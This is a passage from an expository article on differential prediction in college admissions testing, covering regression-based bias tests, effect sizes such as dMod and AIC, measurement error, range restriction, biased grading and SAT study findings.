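Aguinis and Culpepper write that the coefficients of *X* and *M* can still be read as average effects when the model includes the product term. For *M*, this is true only if *X* is centered so that zero is the average score. When *M* is coded as 0 and 1, the coefficient of *X* is the reference group's slope, not an average of the two slopes.

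A slope difference can also come from the scale of the criterion. Rohrer and Arslan explain in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* that interactions such as *b*₃ can appear or disappear when the scale changes, for example when the outcome has a ceiling. College grades usually stop at 4.0. If the highest-scoring students have grades near that limit, the true relationship flattens at the top, and a straight line fitted to the higher-scoring group may be less steep than the other group's, even though one curve fits everyone. Plotting average grades against test scores for each group can reveal this.

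### Why correlations are not enough

*Differential validity* is a difference between groups in the correlation between test scores and grades. It is separate from differential prediction, because a correlation depends on how widely scores vary as well as on the regression line.

In the original example, with parallel lines, the correlation is 0.50 in both groups, so comparing correlations would miss the gap of 0.19 grade points. Comparing correlations can also make a test look biased when it meets Cleary's rule exactly. Suppose that both groups had the line 2.90 + 0.40*z*, with the same scatter around it, but that the focal group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1. The focal group's correlation would then be 0.32.

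Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019) make the same point in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* and credit it to Robert Linn. They consider differential prediction more important for comparing groups because it relates more directly to selection. The 2014 *Standards*, as quoted by Aguinis and colleagues, call correlations "inadequate evidence for or against a differential prediction hypothesis" when groups have unequal averages and variances.

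### Averaging the errors around a common line

The other approach that the 2014 *Standards* mention is to fit one line to everyone and average the prediction errors within each group. Marini and colleagues studied 223,858 students at 171 colleges and fitted one equation per college, ignoring group membership. They subtracted each student's predicted grade from the actual grade and averaged these errors by group across colleges, leaving out a group at any college where it had fewer than 15 students. A negative average means that the equations overpredicted the group's grades.

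Fitting the equation separately for each college matters because colleges grade differently. If one group tended to attend colleges with strict grading, a single regression line fitted to all colleges nationally would overpredict that group's grades, even if the test worked equally well for both groups at every college.

In the example, the common line is about 2.88 + 0.41*z*. At the focal group's average *z* of −0.8, it predicts a grade of 2.55, but focal students average 2.39, so it overpredicts their grades by 0.16. For reference students, it predicts 2.88, but they average 2.90, so it underpredicts their grades by 0.02.

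The common line is much closer to the reference line because reference students supply nine tenths of the data. A regression line with an intercept always makes the errors add up to zero over all students, so

0.9 × (average reference error) + 0.1 × (average focal error) = 0.

The focal group's average error must therefore be nine times as large as the reference group's, in the opposite direction. In the next table, only the focal group's share of the students changes, while both groups' regression lines and score distributions stay the same.

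| Focal share | Common line | Average focal error | Average reference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.90 + 0.40*z* | −0.19 | +0.00 |
| 10% | 2.88 + 0.41*z* | −0.16 | +0.02 |
| 50% | 2.82 + 0.43*z* | −0.08 | +0.08 |
| 90% | 2.74 + 0.41*z* | −0.02 | +0.16 |

The same pair of lines could produce a focal error of −0.16 at one college and −0.08 at another, so a researcher comparing colleges with different mixes of students should compare the separate lines.

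The two errors at the 10% college also differ by only 0.18, although the lines are 0.19 apart. Focal students have lower scores on average, and their grades are lower than the reference line predicts, so including them makes the common line steeper. The steeper line accounts for some of the group difference as if it were an effect of test scores.

The common-line method works for any number of groups at once, and it measures the errors a college would make if it used one equation for all applicants. Its main weakness is that errors in opposite directions cancel. If a test overpredicts the grades of high-scoring focal students and underpredicts those of low-scoring ones, the average error can be zero. A selective college would still consistently overpredict the grades of its focal students, since it admits mostly high scorers.

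### Why significance is not enough

A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if a gap at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time when the true gap was zero. Whether a gap passes this test depends heavily on the number of students. In the example, the standard error of the intercept difference (the typical size of its chance error) is about 2.4 divided by the square root of the number of students.

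| Students | Focal students | Standard error | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.054 | 0.11 |
| 200,000 | 20,000 | 0.0054 | 0.011 |

A researcher with 200 students would usually miss the true gap of 0.19 and might wrongly report that the test was unbiased. With 200,000 students, even a gap of about a hundredth of a grade point would be statistically significant, though it would hardly affect anyone's admission. Slope differences are usually harder to detect than intercept differences.

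Some researchers therefore report *f*², the variance that the added term explains divided by the variance that the larger model leaves unexplained. *Effect size and power in assessing moderating effects of categorical variables*, a review of 30 years of research, found a median *f*² of only 0.002 for differences in slope between groups. Even a value this small can reflect a sizeable difference in slope. In the version of the example with a focal slope of 0.30, *f*² is also about 0.002, but the focal slope is a quarter lower than the reference slope. For students two standard deviations above the reference average, the difference in slope changes the gap between the lines by 0.20 grade points. The *f*² is small here partly because the focal group makes up only a tenth of the students.

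### Measuring the gap with *d*Mod

Nye and Sackett (2017), in *New Effect Sizes for Tests of Categorical Moderation and Differential Prediction*, argued that the limitations of existing methods could mislead researchers about what group differences mean in practice. They proposed several measures of the size of a difference, known as *d*Mod. The basic one is

*d*Mod = (1/*SD*) ∫ [*Ŷ*ref(*x*) − *Ŷ*foc(*x*)] *f*(*x*) d*x*.

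At a test score of *x*, the reference and focal lines predict criterion scores of *Ŷ*ref(*x*) and *Ŷ*foc(*x*). *f*(*x*) is the distribution of test scores in the focal group, and *SD* is the standard deviation of the criterion in the reference group. In practice, a researcher can predict each focal student's grade from both lines, subtract the focal prediction from the reference prediction, average the differences and divide by *SD*. A positive value means that the reference line overpredicts the focal group's results.

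In the example with parallel lines, the reference line is 0.19 higher everywhere and the standard deviation of reference students' grades is 0.81, so *d*Mod is 0.19/0.81, or about 0.24. Unlike the average error around a common line, this figure does not change with the focal group's share of the students. It also gives most weight to scores that many focal students have, so a wide gap at scores that few of them get has little effect.

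This version of *d*Mod can still be zero when the slopes differ. For example, a focal line of 2.74 + 0.20*z* would cross the reference line at the focal average of −0.8, making *d*Mod zero, but the reference line would overpredict the grades of focal students with a *z* of 1 by 0.36. An unsigned version averages the size of the gap and ignores its direction, which gives 0.20 here. Researchers can also calculate overprediction and underprediction separately, as well as the largest gap at any score.

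Dahlke derived simpler ways to estimate these effect sizes, with standard errors, in *On the Quantification and Generalizability of Differential Prediction in Selection Systems* (2019). Dahlke and Sackett then updated the methods in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021) to make combining results across studies easier. The College Board, which owns the SAT, funded that work.

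Dahlke and Sackett also emphasized testing the combination of predictors that an institution uses. Many colleges let high school grades make up for a low test score, so an applicant's prospects depend on the combined prediction. A test used alone can overpredict a group's college grades, and adding high school grades can reduce or eliminate that overprediction. The reverse can happen too. The result depends on how the college weights the predictors, so a finding for an equally weighted combination may not apply to a college that relies mainly on high school grades.

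### Comparing models by AIC and out-of-sample error

Aguinis and Culpepper instead ask which of the three models best predicts new data. They fit each model to training data and measure its prediction errors on separate test data, as developers do with essay scorers.

Their measure of error is

−2LL = *n* [ln(2π) + ln(RSS/*n*) + 1],

where LL is the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the model makes the data, and RSS is the sum of the squared prediction errors in the test data. Lower values are better.

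A researcher with no second set of data can use the Akaike information criterion (AIC). This takes −2LL from the training data and adds a penalty for complexity:

AIC = −2LL + 2*k*.

*k* is the number of coefficients plus one for the error variance, so it is 3 for the common-line model, 4 for the parallel-lines model and 5 for the separate-lines model. In large samples, AIC selects the same model as leaving out one person at a time and predicting that person's outcome from the rest of the data. If the common-line model has the lowest AIC, Aguinis and Culpepper conclude that there is no predictive bias. If another model has the lowest AIC, they use that model to identify the type of bias.

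Simulations tested the method with ten combinations of intercept and slope differences and samples of 1,000 and 5,000. As in the worked example, the focal group made up 10% of each sample and averaged 0.8 lower on the test. The parallel-lines model had the lowest AIC at both sample sizes when the intercept difference was −0.194 and there was almost no slope difference. When the slope difference was 0.278 and there was no intercept difference, the separate-lines model had the lowest AIC at both sizes.

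The choice of model was less stable when the slope difference was small. For one population, with an intercept difference of −0.250 and a slope difference of −0.069, the parallel-lines model had the lowest out-of-sample error in samples of 1,000, but the separate-lines model had the lowest in samples of 5,000. All ten combinations included some difference between the groups, so the simulation could not show how often the method finds bias in an unbiased test. Under standard theory, the chance that the parallel-lines model wrongly beats the common-line model in large samples is about 16%.

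Earlier researchers had used such out-of-sample comparisons for a more practical purpose. Sawyer, in *Using Demographic Information in Predicting College Freshman Grades*, a report for the testing organization ACT, asked whether colleges would predict grades better if their equations took account of students' groups. Accounting for sex improved predictions moderately. For racial and ethnic groups, equations with group terms and separate equations for each group were more often than not less accurate on new data than equations that ignored group.

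That result does not mean the groups had the same regression line. With 20 focal students, as in the smallest sample above, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.17, about as large as the 0.16 overprediction that a college would be trying to correct. Sawyer also found that changes in a college's average grades over time caused more prediction bias than differences between groups did.

### The dispute over *d*Mod and AIC

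Dahlke and Sackett called *d*Mod "ideally suited for use as an effect-size complement to the traditional significance tests", but Aguinis and Culpepper object that Dahlke and Sackett then used it to judge whether predictive bias was present at all. A small *d*Mod cannot show that two regression lines are the same. Aguinis and Culpepper also describe AIC as an inferential measure, in contrast to "merely descriptive statistics". This is a weak argument against *d*Mod, because Dahlke had already derived standard errors for it.

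They also object that if a college rejects an applicant because it underpredicted their grades, it is no consolation that the difference between the lines was not "very large". This is true, but it is not a reason to prefer AIC, which does not show how many applicants would lose places or how large the errors are.

Dahlke and Sackett published their paper before Aguinis and Culpepper proposed the AIC comparison, so it does not address that method. The case for *d*Mod rests on Nye and Sackett's criticism of earlier methods, and much of that criticism also applies to AIC. Adding one term to a model lowers its AIC if −2LL falls by more than 2. In a large sample, this is the same as a significance test at about the 16% level, which is easier to pass than the usual 5% test. In the example with 200 students, the parallel-lines model would have the lower AIC if the estimated gap were at least about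 0.24. With 200,000 students, a gap of 0.008 would be enough.

AIC indicates whether the group terms improve prediction, while *d*Mod estimates how far apart the lines are on average, so the two can give opposite impressions of the same SAT data even when both are calculated correctly. A researcher can give most of this information by reporting the gap in grade points at several test scores, each with a 95% confidence interval. If the estimated gap in the example were −0.19, the interval would run from −0.52 to +0.14 with 200 students, a range that includes both serious overprediction and some underprediction. With 200,000 students, it would run from −0.20 to −0.18.

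## Finding out why two groups have different regression lines

A gap between two regression lines shows that a single equation would mispredict some students' grades, but it does not show why. The test may contain random error, or it may measure one group's ability wrongly. The college may have left a predictor out of the equation, selected its students in a way that changed the lines, or graded one group's work more harshly. Several of these causes can act at once, sometimes in opposite directions.

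### Random error in the test

Random error can separate the lines even when ability relates to grades in exactly the same way in both groups. Aguinis and Culpepper derive this from the classical model, in which an observed score *X* is a true score *T* plus an error *E*. Suppose that grades depend on the true score:

*Y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*T* + *e*,

where *e* is everything else that affects grades and, for now, is unrelated to *T*. The college sees only *X*. The slope of its regression line is the covariance of *X* and *Y* (a measure of how far they vary together) divided by the variance of *X*. The test's random errors have nothing to do with grades, so the covariance is *β*₁ times the variance of *T*. The slope is therefore

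*b*₁ = *β*₁ × variance of *T* / variance of *X* = *β*₁*r*,

where *r* is the test's reliability in that group.

A regression line passes through the point where both variables are at their averages. If *μ* is the group's average true score, its average observed score is also *μ*, because random errors average out, and its average grade is *β*₀ + *β*₁*μ*. The intercept is therefore

*b*₀ = *β*₀ + *β*₁*μ* − *b*₁*μ* = *β*₀ + (*β*₁ − *b*₁)*μ*.

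On a perfectly reliable test *b*₁ equals *β*₁, and the group's average drops out. On any real test it stays in. If two groups share *β*₀, *β*₁ and *r*, their lines are parallel, and the focal line differs from the reference line by

*β*₁ × (1 − *r*) × (focal *μ* − reference *μ*).

If the true slope is 0.5 and the focal group's average score is one unit below the reference group's, the focal line is 0.05 below the reference line at a reliability of 0.9 and 0.15 below it at a reliability of 0.7. The reference line overpredicts the focal group's grades in both cases, although students with the same true score earn the same grades on average, whichever group they are in.

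Two groups can have different regression lines because students with the same observed score do not have the same average true score in both groups. Suppose that the reference group averages 600 on a test and the focal group 500, with a reliability of 0.9. The best estimate of a student's true score is a tenth of the way from the observed score to the group's average. Reference students who score 600 therefore have an average true score of 600, but focal students who score 600 have an average true score of 590. The focal students' scores include an average of 10 points of good luck, which will not carry over to their college courses.

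This mechanism always causes the grades of the group with the lower average score to be overpredicted, as long as higher true scores go with higher grades. If that group gets better grades than its scores predict, something else must explain it.

The formula also gives the size of the effect. In the previous section's main example, the observed slope was 0.40, the focal group averaged 0.8 standard deviations lower on the test, and its line was 0.19 grade points below the reference line. With a reliability of 0.9, random error would account for only about 0.04 points of that gap. Random error could produce the whole gap only if the reliability were about 0.63, and the large admissions tests are far more reliable than that.

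If the test is less reliable in one group, the slopes will differ too. With a true slope of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the observed slopes are 0.45 and 0.40. Reliability can differ without any fault in the test questions, because the same amount of random error makes up a larger share of the variance in a group whose true scores are closer together. Aguinis and Culpepper note that Dahlke and Sackett found lower reliabilities for Black students than for White students, and suggest that underrepresented groups' different cultural frame of reference adds measurement error. The evidence for this is thin. They cite a study of about 110,000 students in which 48.4% of White men who intended to earn a science or engineering degree did so, compared with 35.3% of women from underrepresented groups, but graduation rates do not measure a test's reliability.

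A researcher can check for the effect by estimating the test's reliability in each group, dividing each group's observed slope by that group's reliability, and recomputing the intercepts. Lengthening the test also gives some evidence. By the standard formula, doubling a test's length raises its reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82, which would reduce the gap of 0.15 to about 0.09. A gap with another cause would not shrink in this way.

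Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, removed random error by a different method, two-stage least squares. They used College Board data on students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. They first predicted each student's SAT reading score from other information, including the mathematics and writing scores, and then used this predicted score to forecast college grades. If the errors in the three sections are independent, the predicted score does not contain the reading section's own error.

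With two-stage estimates instead of ordinary regression, the average gap between Black and White students' intercepts shrank from −0.19 to −0.17 grade points, and the Hispanic–White gap from −0.10 to −0.09. These averages suggest that random error explains about a tenth of each gap. Culpepper and colleagues put more weight on statistical significance. Of the 153 cohorts (one college's entrants in one year) with a significant Black–White gap by ordinary regression, 41 no longer had one. This is weak evidence that random error caused the gap in those 41 cohorts, because two-stage estimates are usually less precise, and a gap can lose significance without getting smaller.

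The tenth of the overprediction that comes from random error also matters to a college. Admissions officers see observed scores, so real applicants' grades are still overpredicted. Because the cause is random error, a more reliable test would reduce this part.

### Predictors missing from the equation

Suppose that college grades depend on test scores and high school grades in the same way in both groups:

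college grade = 2.90 + 0.25 × test + 0.30 × high school grades + error,

with both predictors in standard deviations from the reference group's average. Within each group, students who are one standard deviation higher on the test average 0.5 higher in high school grades. A researcher who leaves high school grades out will find a slope of 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.40, because the test score now also stands in for part of what high school grades would have contributed.

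The focal group again averages −0.8 on the test. Given the relationship within groups, its expected average in high school grades is −0.4. If the group has that average, the two lines coincide. Otherwise, focal students have different high school grades from reference students with the same test score, and the equation attributes the effect of that difference to group membership.

| Focal average in high school grades | Gap with the test alone | Gap with both predictors |
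|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.09 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.2 | +0.06 | 0 |

Adding a missing variable therefore changes the gap only if the variable helps predict college grades beyond the test score and the groups differ on it at the same test score. Adding it can also reveal a gap. In the last row, if professors marked focal students down by 0.06, the equation with the test alone would show no gap, and the equation with both predictors would show a gap of −0.06.

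Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003) warned in *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors* that researchers run into this problem when they test the predictors in a selection system one at a time. They studied the problem using data from Project A, a large US Army research project on selecting soldiers.

Missing variables can also affect slopes. In Aguinis and Culpepper's general formula, the observed slope is *β*₁*r* + *ν*, where *ν* is the covariance of *T* and *e* divided by the variance of *X*. If a college gives extra tutoring to focal students with low scores, and the tutoring works, the focal line will be flatter than the reference line. Aguinis and Culpepper also list opportunity to learn, academic advising and being the first in the family to attend college as candidate variables, but they did not measure how much of the gap each one explains.

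Adding every available variable to the regression can also mislead. *Omitted and included variable bias in tests for disparate impact* calls this mistake "included variable bias". Suppose a college steers focal students into remedial classes whatever their scores, and the classes lower their later grades. A researcher who controls for remedial placement will make the gap disappear from the regression, even though the college's treatment of the group caused it.

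Dahlke and Sackett recommend testing the combination of predictors that a college uses, which shows whether its forecasts are accurate. Someone looking for the cause of a gap between the regression lines can also add variables that the college never sees, such as study habits. If study habits explain the gap, the college's forecasts are still wrong by the same amount.

### Grades only for admitted students

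Colleges have no grades for the applicants they rejected. This range restriction badly distorts some statistics and does not affect others. If a college admits every applicant above a test cutoff and considers nothing else, it removes no one who scored above the cutoff, so the average grade at each of those scores stays the same. The slope and intercept of the regression line therefore stay the same too, as long as the true relationship is a straight line. If it is a curve, a line fitted to high scorers will differ from one fitted to all applicants. When the scatter around the straight line is also the same at every score, the typical size of the prediction errors does not change either.

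Selecting people by their test scores changes the test's correlation with later performance and the gap between group averages, but not the regression slope. Roth, Le and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Validity for Cognitive Ability Tests in Employment and Educational Settings*, repeat an example from 1979 in which a test correlates 0.50 with job performance among both Black and White applicants. The groups' average scores are one standard deviation apart, and an employer sets a cutoff that admits 40% of the White applicants. Among the people hired, the correlation is 0.31 for White employees and 0.23 for Black employees. It falls further for Black employees because the cutoff is higher in their group's distribution, which leaves their scores closer together. The gap between the groups' average scores shrinks from 1.0 to about 0.23 standard deviations, while the regression slope is still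 0.50 in both groups.

Roth and colleagues confirmed the unequal narrowing with ACT scores from 277,262 students at 76 institutions. When they simulated a cutoff that admitted 60% of all students, the standard deviation of the scores fell to 74% of its original value for White students and 64% for Black students. In their simulations, this narrowing was enough to explain the difference in average correlations reported for jobs and education (0.34 for White and 0.30 for Black test-takers), but not the larger difference reported for military settings (0.34 and 0.17).

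Few colleges admit students on a test score alone, and selecting on other measures as well can bias the regression coefficients. Suppose that grades equal 0.5 × test + 0.3 × recommendation rating + error in both groups. Both predictors have a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated among applicants. The college admits applicants from the reference group if their test score and rating add up to more than 0. Anyone admitted with a low test score must have had a strong recommendation, so admitted students with low scores earn better grades than would be predicted from their scores alone. In a group that averages zero on both predictors, the slope for the test alone falls from 0.50 among applicants to about 0.36 among admitted students.

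Now suppose the college sets a lower bar for focal applicants and admits those whose sum is above −0.5. Among admitted students with a test score of 0, the reference students have an average rating of 0.80 and the focal students 0.51. The focal students' grades are therefore about 0.09 lower on average. A regression of grades on test scores would overpredict focal students' grades among the admitted students, but not among all applicants.

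Researchers often use the Lawley correction to estimate what the relationships would be without selection. It combines the data on enrolled students with applicants' standard deviations and correlations. The correction assumes straight-line relationships, constant scatter and selection that depends only on the predictors in the data. In the example just given, a researcher could undo the distortion only if the data included the recommendation ratings as well as the test scores.

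The choice of correction can affect even the apparent direction of bias. Aguinis and Culpepper recount a dispute over how well tests predict the job performance of Hispanic applicants. Berry and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the tests often underpredict it. Sackett, Zhang and Berry concluded in 2023, from 119 studies of a government test battery, that the tests overpredict it, depending on the corrections. Sackett and colleagues did not adjust the gap in test scores for range restriction, partly because most of the studies had tested people already in the job. Oh and colleagues objected that employers had presumably not hired those people at random. Sackett and colleagues answered that studies seldom report the information about applicants that a correction needs.

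### Grades that are themselves biased

The regression test cannot distinguish a bias in the criterion from a bias in the test. If professors give every focal student 0.2 grade points less than their work deserves, the focal line drops by 0.2 at every score. If instead every focal student's test score is 50 points too low, the focal line rises, because a focal student who scores 500 has the ability of a reference student who scores 550. On a line with a slope of 0.004, the rise is 50 × 0.004 = 0.2.

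The table gives the focal group's intercept when the reference line is 0.6 + 0.004 × score, ignoring random error.

| | Fair grades | Grades 0.2 too low |
|---|---|---|
| Fair test | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Test scores 50 points too low | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With both biases together, the lines coincide and the test passes Cleary's rule. No calculation on these two variables alone can reveal either bias. (Raters who score essays can hide a machine's bias in the same way.)

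Random error in grades does much less harm than random error in test scores. It lowers the correlation and makes the estimates less precise, but it does not move the regression line.

A researcher who suspects biased grading can repeat the regression with another criterion, such as an exam that professors mark without seeing names. A gap that appears only when professors know whose work they are grading would suggest that their grading is biased. The direction of any such bias is hard to predict. Aguinis and Culpepper cite earlier work suggesting that some professors grade minority students too harshly, some too leniently and some fairly, and they expect the mix to vary by college.

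Course choice makes grade averages hard to compare even when every professor grades fairly. Aguinis and Culpepper cite average grades of 3.36 in education and 2.78 in chemistry, a difference of 0.58. If that difference came entirely from grading standards, a group that took 20 percentage points more of its courses in education and 20 points fewer in chemistry would gain about 0.12 grade points without doing better work. Some of the difference may come from the students, so a researcher has to estimate how hard it is to earn a given grade in each course. Young did this in 1990 by treating courses like test questions of differing difficulty, and the adjusted grades were easier to predict.

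Berry and Sackett (2009), in *Individual Differences in Course Choice Result in Underestimation of the Validity*, avoided grade averages by comparing students within the same course. They had more than 5 million grades for 167,816 students who entered 41 colleges between 1995 and 1997. They correlated SAT scores with the grades in each course, averaged the correlations and corrected them for range restriction. A single grade is less reliable than an average of many, so they estimated the correlation for a composite of as many comparable courses as students took, about 33 over a college career.

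The SAT correlated 0.42 with students' cumulative grade averages and 0.55 with the composite of grades in comparable courses. For high school grades, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.59. Ordinary grade averages therefore understated the variance explained by each predictor by 30 to 40%. The control for grading standards was only partial, because Berry and Sackett could not separate sections of the same course taught by different instructors. The analysis also pooled all students, so it shows that course choice distorts the criterion, but not that it makes any two groups' regression lines differ.

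In *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity of the SAT*, Dahlke, Sackett and Kuncel (2019) compared groups using data on 363,004 students at 107 institutions. After they corrected for both course choice and range restriction, the SAT's correlations with first-year performance did not differ significantly between White students and Black or Hispanic students. The difference between Black and White students was still significant for performance over four years, and the correlations for Asian students were significantly lower than for White students in both the first year and over four years. The SAT also predicted men's grades less well than women's, and controlling for course choice unexpectedly widened that difference.

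The College Board funded the study. The results are about correlations, which can be equal for two groups even when their regression lines are far apart, so they do not show whether course choice explains over- or underprediction.

### Why a fair measure usually gives unequal lines

A test has *measurement invariance* if people with the same underlying ability have the same distribution of scores whatever their group. Roger Millsap proved in the 1990s that when two groups differ in ability, such a test will usually give them different regression lines. Many researchers had assumed that the lines would be the same.

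The argument for random error contains most of the proof. Suppose *T* is now the ability itself and relates to test scores and to grades in the same way in both groups. The lines then differ by *β*₁(1 − *r*) times the difference in average ability. This difference is zero only if the test measures ability without error, ability has no effect on grades, or the groups have the same average ability. If the averages are equal but ability varies more in one group, the test's reliability differs between the groups, and so do the slopes.

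*Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (Millsap, 1998) gives two theorems on when intercepts can differ even though the test and the criterion both measure the groups equivalently. An intercept difference is therefore not in itself evidence of a measurement fault. Conversely, if two groups differ in average ability but share a regression line, then, except in unusual cases, the test or the criterion must measure them differently.

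Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) point out in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that a developer whose test overpredicts a lower-scoring group can make it pass Cleary's rule by adding questions that are biased against that group. In the earlier example, the focal line is 0.05 too low at a reliability of 0.9, where the observed slope is 0.45. Lowering every focal student's score by 0.05/0.45, or about 0.11 standard deviations, would bring the lines together. A less reliable test needs more bias to pass. At a reliability of 0.7, the scores would have to be lowered by 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43 standard deviations.

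Borsboom and colleagues also object that the regression can be run the other way, predicting test scores from grades, with the opposite result. Suppose the test in this example has a reliability of 0.9 and grades have a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The test measures ability identically in both groups, but the usual regression overpredicts the focal group's grades by 0.05, which looks like a small bias in its favor. In the reverse regression, focal students average about 0.78 lower on the test than reference students with the same grades, which looks like a large bias against them.

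They prefer to define bias by measurement invariance for these reasons, and because the choice of criterion and of when to measure it is partly arbitrary. They do not claim that this makes selection fair. They prove that if two groups differ in average ability but not in spread, an invariant test with a common cutoff will accept a larger share of the suitable applicants from the higher-scoring group than from the other, which Cole's rule forbids.

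Colleges have good reason to run the regression test, because they choose among applicants by observed scores and need to know what grades those scores predict. But equal regression lines do not show that an admissions test measures everyone's ability equally well. The test's developer should investigate that separately.

Millsap complained in 2007 that researchers almost never examined both properties in the same data. Culpepper and colleagues, including Millsap, later examined both using 247 cohorts for the Black–White comparison and 264 for the Hispanic–White one. They treated the SAT reading, mathematics and writing scores as measures of one general ability. They assumed that the reading section measures this ability in the same way in every group, then tested whether students with the same ability score equally on the other two sections.

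On writing, Black and Hispanic students scored on average within about 0.02 standard deviations of White students with the same general ability. On mathematics, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than White students with the same general ability, and Hispanic students scored 0.19 lower. The mathematics difference was significant at the 1% level in 74.5% of the Black–White cohorts and 29.9% of the Hispanic–White cohorts.

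This is not yet evidence that the mathematics questions are biased. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge that the result would be the same if schools had left Black students further behind in mathematics than in reading. A fair mathematics test should reflect that difference in skill. The result also depends on assuming that the reading section is fair.

They suggest, more tentatively, that the Black–White difference in mathematics measurement helps to cause the gap between regression lines. Among cohorts where this difference was significant, 65.6% also had a significant intercept gap, compared with 34.5% of the other cohorts. But larger cohorts are more likely to produce significant results on both tests, which could create this pattern without any causal link. The direction of the gap is also a problem for this explanation, because a section that gave Black students scores that were too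 low would raise their regression line and lead to underprediction, whereas the average gap in these data was an overprediction.

### The case against relying on Cleary's test

Meade and Tonidandel (2010), in *Not Seeing Clearly With Cleary*, argued that industrial psychologists relied too heavily on the regression test and often misread it. In their view, it "fails to tell us what we really want to know", because a difference between the groups' regression lines may come from the criterion, unreliability in the test being studied or a missing predictor. They added that the regression test often misses real slope differences in small samples and often finds intercept differences that do not exist. They also thought that eliminating differential prediction could be impossible in some cases and undesirable in others.

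Random error produces an intercept difference between two groups even when people of equal ability perform equally well in both. Among people with equal observed scores, however, the groups do differ in average performance, and an employer who ignores this difference will make consistent errors.

According to *June '10 IOP Part II* (2010), a blog post for personnel specialists, Meade and Tonidandel recommended first checking the questions and the whole test for measurement differences, then comparing the groups' averages on both the test and the criterion, in standard deviation units, before running any regression. This comparison can expose problems that a regression coefficient obscures. For example, if one group performs better at a job but scores no higher on the test, an employer who hires by test score will hire fewer of its members than their performance would justify. Whether that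 is unfair depends on what the employer and society want from the selection. Meade and Tonidandel wanted psychologists to stop using the term "test bias", which conflates these issues, and not to assume that a test with differential prediction is unusable.

Checks for bias in individual questions can miss bias that affects the whole test, because they usually compare people with the same total score. If bias makes every question harder for one group by the same amount, it also lowers that group's total scores, so no single question stands out.

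The journal printed several replies. Some commentators doubted that ordinary practitioners could carry out the analyses, and Meade and Tonidandel partly conceded this. Others pointed out that the methods suit a single test with many questions better than a selection system that combines several tests or an overall rating. Another objection was to giving a fixed recipe when every selection problem is different, and the subtitle of Putka, Trippe and Vasilopoulos (2010), *Diagnosing When Evidence of Bias Is Problematic*, refers to "methodological cookbooks". Borneman proposed combining studies by meta-analysis to deal with small samples. Colarelli, Han and Yang questioned the groups themselves, since people can belong to more than one and researchers must decide where to draw the boundaries.

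In their reply, *Final Thoughts on Measurement Bias and Differential Prediction* (2010), Meade and Tonidandel clarified the scope of their advice but still held that the profession should revisit its reliance on Cleary's model. The 2018 principles of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology show that the profession has not abandoned that model.

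## What studies of college admissions tests have found

Researchers have run the regression test on the SAT since the 1960s. On average, Black and Hispanic students earn lower college grades than a single equation for all students predicts, and women earn higher ones. Researchers disagree about how much these gaps vary between colleges, whether slopes differ as well as intercepts, and whether overprediction counts as bias.

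### From three colleges to 348 cohorts

In the mid-1960s Cleary had trouble finding colleges to study. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and some integrated colleges had too few for a regression. Most colleges kept no record of race. At two eastern state colleges, with about 5,000 and 10,000 students, two people classified students by race from their identification photographs. Cleary compared the Black students at the first college with a random sample of White students and with a second White sample matched on curriculum and class, in case different courses of study explained a gap. Where she could get high school rank, she used it alongside SAT scores.

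Cleary found no significant difference between the regression lines at the two eastern colleges. At the third, in the Southwest, the lines differed, and the common line overpredicted Black students' grades. She described the test as slightly biased there, in favor of Black students, and warned that three colleges could not support a general conclusion. The eastern results are weak evidence that the lines were equal. The second college had only 148 Black students, and with a group that small, a gap of a tenth of a grade point would usually go undetected.

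George Temp repeated the comparison in 1971 at 13 integrated institutions, looking particularly for underprediction of Black students' grades. Most studies from then on found a small average overprediction instead. John Young's 2001 review for the College Board covered 49 studies published since 1974. On a four-point grade scale, the average overprediction was 0.11 for Black students and 0.08 for Hispanic students, and the average underprediction for women was 0.06.

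Mattern and Patterson (2013), who worked for the College Board, used a much larger sample in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, with records of more than 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. They treated each college's entrants in each year as a separate cohort and dropped cohorts with fewer than 15 students in either comparison group. Intercept differences explained an additional 0.4% to 3.2% of the variance in first-year grades, and slope differences explained an additional 0.1% to 1.3%, depending on the groups and the statistical corrections. They called this minimal differential prediction, although a sizeable gap between groups can add very little to the explained variance when the focal group is small.

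They also published the variances and covariances for all 348 cohorts, from 176 colleges, in a 384-page appendix. In 2016, Aguinis and colleagues used it to recalculate the results. The next table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual grades, before and after adding a group term to the equation.

| Group term added | SAT alone | High school grades alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
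| Female or male | 0.367 → 0.402 | 0.370 → 0.382 | 0.468 → 0.482 |
| Black or White | 0.366 → 0.376 | 0.384 → 0.408 | 0.473 → 0.479 |
| Hispanic or White | 0.354 → 0.359 | 0.373 → 0.392 | 0.464 → 0.468 |

Knowing a student's race or ethnicity improves predictions of college grades most when the college uses only high school grades. This suggests that a college that stopped using the SAT would overpredict Black and Hispanic students' grades by more than before. By contrast, knowing a student's sex helps most when the college uses only the SAT, so high school grades evidently capture part of what makes women do better in college than their test scores predict.

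### How much the gaps vary between colleges

Aguinis and colleagues then combined the cohorts' regressions to test whether the gaps were similar across cohorts, a property they named *differential prediction generalization*. Robert Linn had noticed in 1973 that the gaps differed across 22 colleges, but some variation is inevitable when samples are small. Aguinis and colleagues therefore estimated how much variation remained after accounting for sample size, range restriction, each group's share of the students, and the average and spread of each group's scores.

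| Comparison | Cohorts | Average gap in first-year grades | Cohorts with a significant gap | Variance between cohorts left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | 339 | +0.15 | 81% | 19% |
| Black minus White | 247 | −0.19 | 62% | 29% |
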